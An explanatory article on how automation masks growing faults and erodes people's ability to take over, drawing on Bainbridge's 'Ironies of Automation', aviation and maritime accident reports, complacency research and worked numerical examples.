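# How reliance on automation hides risk, and why people may be unable to take over when it is switched off

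## What people are left to do after a task is automated

Automation is the use of a machine or program, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do a task that a person did or could do. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey, control systems keep chemical plants at the right temperature, and office software routes invoices and drafts letters. People usually still have to watch the machine and do its job when it stops. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and tools, have worried about this arrangement since the 1970s. While a machine performs well, faults can build up unnoticed, and the people who would take over can lose practice and knowledge or become too few to do the work.

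In March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that locks up a victim's computers until the victim pays) spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. The company cut its network links and turned off its servers. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, a senior vice president at Hydro, recalls that where production stopped, some machines had run automatically for so long that nobody in the workforce had experience of operating them by hand. An operator could have worked beside one of these machines for years without learning how to run it manually. Molland also recalls that some of the buttons had been removed in efficiency drives. Retired workers came back to offer their help, and newspapers wrote that pensioners had saved the company, which Molland thinks goes too far.

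A takeover happens when a person resumes a task that automation was doing. The fallback is the people, tools, records and procedures needed to keep the work going after the automation stops. Hydro's fallback included people who had retired.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how an operator ends up in that position. She wrote mainly about process industries, with examples from the flight deck, and used "irony" strictly, to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one would expect.

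Bainbridge argued that designers who think of operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to get rid of them. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. They can also automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with a collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Bainbridge sorted these into monitoring, which means checking that the automatic system works as it should, and takeover, which means taking over from the system or calling in somebody more experienced to do it.

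When a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the problem, it is hard to see what basis the operator has for judging them.

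That claim is probably too strong in general. A person who could never calculate the right valve settings can still see that a tank is overflowing, and checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Her point is strongest when results arrive late, or when good and bad decisions look the same until something breaks.

An operator who takes over needs the manual skill to steady the process and the ability to work out what has gone wrong. When moving a process from one level to another, an experienced operator needs only a few actions to bring the output smoothly to the new value, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Bainbridge worried that a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one after a long spell of monitoring. When the output starts to swing, this operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their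 own control is clumsy, and steadying the output takes attention they need for the diagnosis.

Operators seldom need to take over unless something is wrong with the process, and then the usual actions may not work. They therefore need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but they have less skill and a heavier workload. Calling a supervisor only passes the problem to someone who has not been practising either.

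Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get practice through their normal work, because they spend part of every day controlling the process and thinking about it. When operators are almost never needed, somebody has to provide that practice deliberately, and she discussed simulators and periods of hands-on control as ways to do it. This is awkward for anyone who bought the system to save on operators, and after many trouble-free years the training budget looks easy to cut.

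Bainbridge criticized designs that keep a person as the safeguard while taking away what makes that person good at it. She did not argue that automation does more harm than good, and her paper has no figures that could settle that question. A machine that fails once in ten years may leave everyone safer, even if the takeover goes badly when it does fail.

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* with office work in mind. Their paper, *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reached a conclusion similar to Bainbridge's. People come to rely on a system that works, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and then struggle to respond when the technology fails. They also warned that most of this research is about people controlling complex technical systems, often in emergencies, and does not transfer directly to an office. It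 is therefore reasonable to expect Bainbridge's argument to hold for invoices and approvals, but this still needs its own evidence.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out many steps with little human direction. People who use agents are left with both of the jobs Bainbridge described. They approve actions and check output, and they have to step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight to limit risk, including the ability to monitor a system, interpret its output and override it. But agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, which is the old problem of checking automated work at a higher speed, and users are also trying to get their own work done.

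According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), generative AI extends the human role from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work. An operator can check a boiler against its target temperature, but a long report or a piece of code often has no single right answer to compare it with.

### In the loop and out of it

Monitoring and takeover both depend on situation awareness, which is perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and predicting its state in the near future. Mica Endsley gave this definition in 1995, and Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) use it in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. A driver with good situation awareness sees brake lights ahead, understands that the lane is slowing, and expects the van alongside to pull out.

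Someone doing a task keeps track of much of what is happening without trying. A driver who is steering looks at the road repeatedly and gets constant feedback from the wheel and pedals. Bainbridge observed that plant operators keep in mind the conclusions and predictions they have drawn from readings, rather than the raw readings themselves. Forming these takes time, which is why operators of manual plants might come in well before their shift began.

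A person is "out of the loop" when they watch automation do a task and so lack the situation awareness they would get from doing it themselves. The phrase probably refers to the control loop in engineering, in which a controller senses a system's state, acts on it, and senses the result. Merat and colleagues found one of the earliest uses of the phrase in a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent for a system in which a computer could direct aircraft without the human controller.

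People have never agreed on what "the loop" means. Merat and colleagues formed a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan, and its members disagreed about it too. For driving, they agreed on three categories, which they treat as regions on a continuum. A driver is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when monitoring without controlling, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even with both hands on the wheel.

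Their division helps describe what a driver is doing at a given moment. The broader meaning matters more for takeover, because a conscientious watcher who is clearly "on the loop" by their definition may still know less about the process than someone who had been running it.

### Four ways automation stops

Automation can shut down because of a failure, the system's own safety logic, an attack or outage, or somebody's decision. The cause determines whether the operator gets any warning, whether the displays still work, and whether anyone can restart the system.

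An automated system can fail without giving any sign, as one did at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, on the day of the great North American blackout of 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the company's alarm software failed at 14:14. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a power line that had briefly tripped, and at 15:19 it telephoned again to confirm the event. FirstEnergy's operator replied that they had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Nobody in the control room told the IT staff that the computers seemed not to be updating until 15:42. For almost an hour and a half, the operators did not know that they could not trust their displays, so they had no reason to restart the system.

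As a safety measure, designers often build a system to halt when it receives data it cannot process, because they would rather have no output than wrong output. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes such a case at the company that runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom. On 28 August 2023 its software received a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points relevant to the route shared the code DVL: Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software matched the wrong one, so the aircraft appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The system disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from the controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and also disconnected itself, about 20 seconds after the software first received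 the plan.

Staff had no time to prepare for that stop, but other equipment still worked, and they could type in flight plans by hand. Restarting is unlikely to work while the input that caused the problem is still in the queue, as the backup's failure had just shown. Pilots can face a harder situation, because if an autopilot disconnects when its airspeed readings become unreliable, the crew has to fly with the same readings.

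An attack, or a power or network outage, can disable the tools people need to work manually as well as the automation. After the attack on Hydro, staff could not use a printer, so the warning at the main entrance was handwritten. Its factories lost their order books and customer lists, and people searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. One plant, at Lichtervelde in Belgium, carried on more or less as normal because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday. Hydro could not switch its old system back on because the attackers still had access to it. Building a secure replacement from a separate backup took weeks and months.

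Finally, somebody may withdraw a system that works. An emergency stop, often called a kill switch, switches a system off quickly and on purpose. The AI company Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a hurry on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, barring foreign nationals from using them. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, while its other models kept running. The US government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved organisations in the United States.

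A deliberate withdrawal is in some ways the mildest of these events. Whoever orders it can choose to give notice, the users' other tools keep working, and the system can come back undamaged. But the people who depend on the system don't decide whether they get notice or whether it comes back. Anthropic had released the two models only days earlier, so hardly anyone can have lost a skill by relying on them. If the same order applied to a system that people had used for ten years, many more of them could have lost the skills to work without it.

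### Tasks that can stop and tasks that cannot

When automation stops, the task it was doing may still have to be done. An office can usually leave its invoices until Monday, but an aircraft in the air still has to land, and patients on a hospital ward still need their medicines.

Bainbridge recommended that where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machine should shut it down automatically, so that nobody has to take over. Where the process must instead be kept stable, the right response depends on how fast a failure develops. If the process can run safely without intervention for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and respond manually. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are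 unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

Real work includes many tasks that can be safely interrupted and many that cannot. After the British flight-planning failure, managers could hold back aircraft at European airports by giving them later departure slots, but they could not hold back aircraft already on their way. Safety also depends on how long the interruption lasts, since a task that can safely stop for an hour may not be able to stop for a month. Most of Hydro's factories could keep producing without the office network, but not for long.

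The harm from a shutdown thus depends on what was already wrong when it came, who is there to take over, and what the takeover requires of them. Risk can build up unseen while the results stay good. Bainbridge briefly noted one way this happens, which is that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend can no longer be controlled.

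## How automation hides a growing problem

Automation can hide a problem by correcting for its effects so well that the results stay normal. If someone leaves an attic window open in a heated house in autumn, the boiler burns more gas, and it runs longer as the nights get colder, so the thermometer in the hall still reads 20 degrees. One night in January, the boiler is already running all the time and the house starts to cool. The family thinks the boiler broke that night, but it still works, and heat has been escaping through the window for months.

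Bainbridge called this effect camouflage and recommended that automatic equipment also check for unusual movement in the variables it controls. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" because a gradual decline in performance is harder for a monitor to notice. She therefore advised against copying gradual decline in machines, though it is often considered a strength in people.

### A worked example

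Suppose a controller has to hold a reading at zero while a disturbance pushes the reading up. The push grows steadily, reaching 0.5*t* units per minute after *t* minutes. The controller cancels the push exactly, up to a limit of 10 units per minute.

For the first 20 minutes the reading stays at zero. At minute 20 the disturbance reaches 0.5 × 20 = 10 units per minute, which is the most the controller can correct. After that, the uncancelled push is 0.5*t* − 10, which rises from 0 at minute 20 to 5 units per minute at minute 30. It averages 2.5 units per minute over those ten minutes, so the deviation at minute 30 is 2.5 × 10 = 25 units. In general, the deviation after minute 20 is 0.25 × (*t* − 20)².

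| Minute | Disturbance (units per minute) | Correction (units per minute) | Deviation (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The disturbance grew at the same rate throughout, and the correction had been rising since the start, but an operator who sees only the deviation will think that something broke shortly after minute 20. Someone doing the controller's job by hand would have had to push a little harder every minute, and would probably have wondered why.

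Now suppose somebody switches the controller off at minute 16. The reading is zero, but nothing now corrects the push of 8 units per minute. If the operator does nothing for two minutes, the push grows from 8 to 9, averaging 8.5, and the deviation reaches 8.5 × 2 = 17 units. With the controller left on, the deviation would not have reached 17 until a little after minute 28.

If the automation had been switched off at minute 4, the push would have been 2 units per minute, and two minutes of inaction would have produced a much smaller deviation of 2.5 × 2 = 5 units. The reading is zero at both minute 4 and minute 16, so it cannot be used to choose a safe moment to switch off.

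Something similar happens outside control rooms. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat use the term decompensation for what happens when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as challenges mount. Their examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management. A fire chief might contain a spreading fire by sending in one spare crew after another. The fire would look under control until no crews were left.

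### A smooth handover can still leave out the reason

Control engineers can prevent much of the jolt at minute 16 with bumpless transfer, which starts manual control from the machine's last output. Engineer Brian Hrankowsky writes on ISA Interchange, an industrial automation blog, that almost everyone in the plants he knows uses the term to mean that the controller's output does not change when it switches from automatic to manual. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Bumpless Transfer?* explains that the operator then adjusts the output from that value.

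In the worked example, bumpless transfer at minute 16 would leave the correction at 8 units per minute. The uncancelled push would then start at 0 instead of 8 and reach 1 after two minutes. It would average 0.5, so the deviation would be 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit instead of 17.

This gives the operator time, but the operator still doesn't know why the output was 8. A leak, a sticking valve or a cold day could each produce the same number. The operator also can't tell from the last output that the correction was 7.5 a minute ago and will need to be 8.5 a minute from now. An operator who thinks 8 looks too high and resets it to its usual value of zero will remove the entire correction and let the disturbance take full effect.

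An autopilot can hand over control much more roughly. If it has been holding the control wheel to one side and then disconnects, the wheel can swing back before the pilot has hold of it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list a "late or bumpy" transfer of control among the circumstances that can turn a minor cockpit problem into a serious one.

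### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, reconstructed what happened from the flight data recorder. Its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the sequence almost second by second.

The aircraft was at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours into the flight, and on autopilot. Shortly after 10:10 Pacific time it hit some turbulence, and the automatic throttle reduced power and then increased it. Three engines responded, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not.

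An aircraft with more thrust on the left than on the right turns and rolls to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The 747's autopilot could not use the rudder, so it used only the control surfaces on the wings to hold the aircraft level. It could turn the control wheel only about 23 degrees.

By 10:12:30 the autopilot had turned the wheel about 7 degrees to the left. The engine failed completely about 12 seconds later, and by 10:13:05 the wheel was at about 20 degrees. At 10:13:43 it reached its limit of 22.9 degrees. Throughout, the wings stayed within a few degrees of level, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes.

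The aircraft then began to roll slowly to the right. It passed through wings-level at 10:13:58, and by 10:14:33 it was banked 23 degrees to the right. Seventeen seconds later, it was banked 64 degrees.

The captain was watching the airspeed, which had dropped from about 251 knots to 221. He tried to descend using the autopilot, then disconnected it at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. Over the next few seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the correction while the engine was still dead. Ten seconds after he disconnected the autopilot, the wheel was 59 degrees to the right, which made the roll worse.

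The aircraft rolled over, with its nose as much as 68 degrees below the horizon, and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The attitude indicators, which show whether an aircraft is level, rotated so far that the pilots thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet, and stabilised it at about 9,500. The forces of the descent had torn large pieces off the tail. Two people were seriously injured, but the crew landed safely at San Francisco.

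The NTSB found that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The agency named as the probable cause the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Masking explains the first part of this accident better than the second. Until 10:13:58, the attitude indicator showed the captain almost nothing unusual. Only the control wheel showed how much the autopilot was compensating, and pilots did not normally scan it with the other instruments. For the next 50 seconds, however, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right, which the captain missed because he was absorbed in the airspeed.

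The NTSB thought the crew had more than enough time to prevent the loss of control. The same engine had lost power on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued to their destinations. More than three and a half minutes passed between the first engine trouble and the loss of control, but a crew that noticed nothing until the autopilot reached its limit would have had about a minute to act.

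Boeing's training manual recommended a procedure that would have helped. After an engine failure, the pilot should adjust the rudder trim until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. The rudder trim stays in place when the autopilot is disconnected, so this works rather like a bumpless transfer done by hand. Adjusting the trim also shows the pilot how much correction the aircraft needs.

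### Ice on Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120 with 29 people on board, was descending towards Detroit on autopilot. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), ice had begun to degrade the aircraft's performance about five minutes before the autopilot disconnected. When NASA recreated the conditions in an icing tunnel, the ice was at most a quarter of an inch thick and as rough as sandpaper. It was also partly see-through, so the pilots may not have been able to see it.

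Just before 3:54 p.m., an air traffic controller told the crew to turn left. The autopilot started the turn, but the aircraft soon began to bank more quickly than the turn required. The autopilot responded by turning the control wheel increasingly to the right while the aircraft continued to roll left.

A pilot flying by hand would have felt this as a growing force on the wheel. It was much harder to see, because the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank stayed under 30 degrees until about eight seconds before the crew lost control. By then both pilots were dealing with the low airspeed.

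When the bank passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The wheel swung from about 18 degrees right to about 19 degrees left in less than two seconds, and the bank increased to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The pilots responded within a second but could not recover, and everyone on board died. The aircraft's automatic "bank angle" warning was set to 50 degrees, past the angle at which the autopilot disconnected, and it sounded five seconds after the disconnection.

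The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed the force and avoided the loss of control. It compared the accident with Westair Flight 7233, in which the same type of aircraft also got into trouble in icing conditions. The Westair pilots felt the aircraft shudder and disconnected the autopilot, so they were flying by hand when it began to roll from side to side. They dropped 600 feet below their assigned altitude but recovered. The comparison supports the NTSB's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the Westair crew had also switched on their deicing boots, the inflatable strips that break ice off the front of the wings.

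The autopilot was only part of the explanation. The NTSB identified the probable cause as failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which had inadequate icing standards, did not ensure that airlines adopted an approved deicing procedure, and did not require adequate minimum speeds. With less ice or more speed, there might have been no dangerous roll for the autopilot to hide.

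Before the accident, Comair's manuals warned that the autopilot could mask changes in handling, and banned its use in icing caused by unusually large droplets. But pilots can follow such a ban only if they recognise that kind of icing. After the accident, the NTSB recommended that crews of propeller-driven airliners disconnect the autopilot whenever they turn on their anti-ice systems. This rule is more practical because pilots know whether those systems are on, but it gives them more work during descents in bad weather, when they are already busy.

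### The case for correcting

Automatic correction is useful despite these accidents, because most disturbances never grow beyond the controller's limit. Suppose the disturbance in the worked example grows for 12 minutes, to 6 units per minute, then fades at the same rate, reaching zero at minute 24. It averages 3 units per minute, so without correction it would move the reading by 3 × 24 = 72 units. With the controller on, the reading stays at zero and nobody has to do anything.

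An autopilot deals with disturbances like this all the time, and investigators write a report about one only when the autopilot reaches its limit. Two accidents therefore provide very little evidence about whether autopilots make flying more dangerous overall.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that the trouble comes from poor feedback rather than from automation itself, noting that airline accident rates had fallen as automation spread. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As an engine lost power, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". An autopilot can make the same corrections without alerting the crew.

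Norman supported this with the case of a fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA in 1987. A crew member noticed that the fuel level was falling in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. While he went to look at the wing, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed a fuel imbalance of what turned out to be about 2,000 pounds. The autopilot had been compensating for the leak, and disconnecting it exposed the problem, as on the China Airlines flight. But this crew was expecting trouble and still had enough control to deal with it.

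Norman used the 1979 crash of a commuter flight on Cape Cod to show that poor feedback can cause an accident without any automation. The captain became incapacitated, and may even have died, during the approach. The first officer made nearly all the required calls and got no answer, but this captain seldom answered anyway. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The Cape Cod crash also weakens Norman's thought experiment, which works only if the first officer speaks up and the captain listens.

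In the China Airlines and fuel-leak cases, the crews technically had the information, because the control wheel was turning in front of them. Woods and Sarter heard similar complaints from pilots, who described parts of their cockpit automation as strong but sometimes silent. One pilot remarked that changes could creep in "unless you stare at it". Good feedback has to attract attention when the correction becomes unusual, which is harder than making the information available.

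### Warnings before the limit

An alarm can warn the operator before the controller reaches its limit, but setting it to sound earlier also makes false alarms more likely. In the worked example, a warning at 5 units per minute would sound at minute 10, ten minutes before the limit, but it would also sound for the harmless disturbance that peaked at 6. A warning at 8 would not sound for the harmless disturbance, but would leave only four minutes. A plant may have hundreds of controllers, so a low threshold on each could produce so many alarms that operators learn to ignore them.

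Norman warned against this kind of alarm, in which each instrument has a single threshold. He wanted continual feedback, more like the ordinary talk of an experienced crew, but admitted that "we do not yet know how to do it".

After the Comair accident, the NTSB recommended an audible warning when an aircraft's bank or pitch first exceeds the maximum its autopilot would normally command. The maker of a ground-proximity warning system said it could adjust a recent model to give this warning for bank. The Comair flight's normal bank limit was about 25 degrees, so the warning would have come roughly ten seconds before the autopilot disconnected.

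The NTSB thought that the pilots "might" then have avoided the disaster. Its simulator work suggests that ten seconds could have been enough, because lowering the angle at which the wings met the air would have prevented the loss of control at most points in the roll, even as late as the disconnection. But the NTSB tested only what the aircraft could do, not whether pilots would notice the warning, understand it and act in time, so the warning's benefit remains a reasonable guess.

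A warning based on effort might have helped the China Airlines crew more. The autopilot reached its limit 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An alert at 20 degrees of wheel would have come more than a minute and a half before he disconnected it, leaving plenty of time to use the rudder. But the captain was so absorbed in the airspeed that he might not have responded.

The FAA has also used automatic disconnection to make pilots take over earlier. AINonline's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes an order requiring this on the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small propeller aircraft. The concern was that the autopilot could keep raising the nose until the aircraft stalled (its wings lost much of their lift). The required system disconnects the autopilot before then so that the pilot can detect and prevent the stall. The article raises the question of why the FAA had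 not required the same on other aircraft, including the type Comair was flying.

Early disconnection leaves the pilot with a smaller problem. In the worked example, a pilot who takes over at minute 10 initially faces a push of 5 units per minute, compared with 10 at minute 20. But disconnecting early also removes the correction while the controller could still provide it, even when the disturbance is about to fade.

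A graph of the controller's effort over time would show the trend while the correction keeps running. In the worked example, the line would rise steadily from the first minute. The graph would also give an operator some of the history that bumpless transfer leaves out. But someone would have to keep looking at it, and people tend to check a system less after it has worked well for years.

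## Why people stop checking a system that works

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its risks warrant because it has been reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

In one experiment, 40 people ran a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the percentage switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing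 one.

Some of the routines with constant reliability had low reliability, so high reliability can't be the only reason people stop checking. People probably judge how much attention a machine needs, then stop revising that judgment when nothing changes.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. They missed failures only when they had other tasks to do.

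In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency mainly by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks tends to pay less attention to one that a machine seems to be handling. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. If they are right, a pilot who is told to watch the automation more closely will have to watch something else less.

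### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only reduce its power to idle. Unlike a complacent pilot, who doesn't look at the engine readings, a pilot with automation bias may look at them and still follow the alert.

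Complacency and automation bias overlap, because automation bias also includes failing to act when the machine gives no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that attention plays a part in both. They concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training may still reduce it, since some programmes have made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

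*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment on doctors reading chest X-rays. Doctors who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than doctors who received accurate advice. This was true whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague, so the doctors may have been too ready to follow advice of any kind. Some of the gap may also be due to the accurate advice improving performance.

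An omission can be harder for a doctor to catch than wrong advice, because it gives the doctor nothing to disagree with. Shin tested how often AI models leave out something important. He wrote 64 radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest that was compressing a lung. When he asked four models for all significant findings, they almost always reported the dangerous one. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in only 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The effect varied widely across the seven models in the study, and one flagship model showed little of it.

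A doctor who reads an accurate account of the nodule may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Going back to the scan might not help if the doctor is also thinking only about nodules. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized gorilla added to the scan. In a test of 24 scenarios, a separate AI check with an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. Shin did not test how many of the omissions doctors would have caught.

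### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who rarely checks a reliable system may be doing the right thing, but will still occasionally miss a failure. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the design.

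Checking a system only rarely can be sensible. Suppose, as a simple model, that a system fails *r* times a day on average, an unnoticed failure costs *d* dollars a day, and each check costs *c* dollars. An operator who checks every *T* days spends *c*/*T* dollars a day on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, so failures cost *rdT*/2 dollars a day. The total, *c*/*T* + *rdT*/2, is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*)).

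An operator can reasonably check a system less often as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a check costs $20, an unnoticed failure costs $1,000 a day, and the system fails once in 100 days. Checking every 2 days keeps the total cost of checks and failures lowest, at $20 a day. If the system becomes a hundred times more reliable, failing once in 10,000 days, the best interval is ten times as long, at 20 days, and the total cost falls to $2 a day. A failure will then go unnoticed for ten days on average, and an investigator may well call the operator complacent, even though checking more often would have cost more on average.

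In the model, damage accumulates steadily. The model would therefore be a poor fit for a ship drifting towards a shoal, where the error does almost no damage until the ship runs aground.

Missed failures alone therefore don't prove that people check too little. An experiment has to record how often they looked, perhaps by tracking their eyes, and compare that with how often they should have looked. The right amount depends on how often failures happen, how much harm a missed failure would do and how important the other tasks are. Participants also need a way to know these things. The 1993 experiment showed that people detected fewer failures under some conditions, but it didn't show that they divided their attention badly.

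*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used previously reported data from a flight simulation with one automated task. In its model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking less. People with constant, highly reliable automation did check less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

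Accident investigators often use the word "complacency" with much less evidence. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed track-worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005 and identified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. Aerossurance raises the possibility that this was partly a convenient label.

### What a clean record can prove

To decide how often to check a system, an operator needs to know how often it fails. A record with no failures gives less information about this than people might expect.

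Suppose a system has run for 1,000 days without failing, and that it has the same chance *p* of failing each day, independently of the other days. The probability of 1,000 days without a failure is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 3 in 1,000. If *p* were higher, a run this long would happen less than one time in 20.

A system that has run for nearly three years without a failure could still have a daily failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 365 days is 1 − 0.997^365, or about 67%.

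| Days without a failure | 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 8.2 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 in 1,000 | 67% |
| 3,650 | 0.82 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 36,500 | 0.082 in 1,000 | 3% |

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. Someone who began by treating every daily failure rate as equally likely would, after 1,000 days without a failure, put the chance of one within the next year at about 27%. But bringing the upper limit for one year down to 1% would take about 300 years of operation without a failure. A manufacturer can reach that limit sooner by pooling the records of many machines, provided that the machines and their surroundings are alike.

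The calculation also depends on the future resembling the past. A thousand days of operation in good weather provide almost no evidence of how a system will cope with ice. If a controller is masking a growing fault, the record will show no problem until the controller reaches its limit.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about an hour into the voyage. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This estimate did not allow for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour for more than 33 hours.

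The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps that lasted one second in total, and showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on its screen. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected an external alarm. It also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to check for that marking. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions and kept steering by them.

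The autopilot had an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and on this voyage it was set to sound if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same heading and speed readings, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm did not sound.

The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart by hand every hour, using coordinates from the GPS receiver. The master visited the bridge several times and saw that the chart matched the electronic map. Since both used the GPS position, they would have matched even if that position was wrong.

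The ship could also find its position with Loran-C, a radio system that used stations on land. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. But the second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two. A depth alarm could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, the harbour setting, instead of its usual 3 metres.

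On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target at about the time and place he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer, who took over the watch at eight o'clock, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

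At 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

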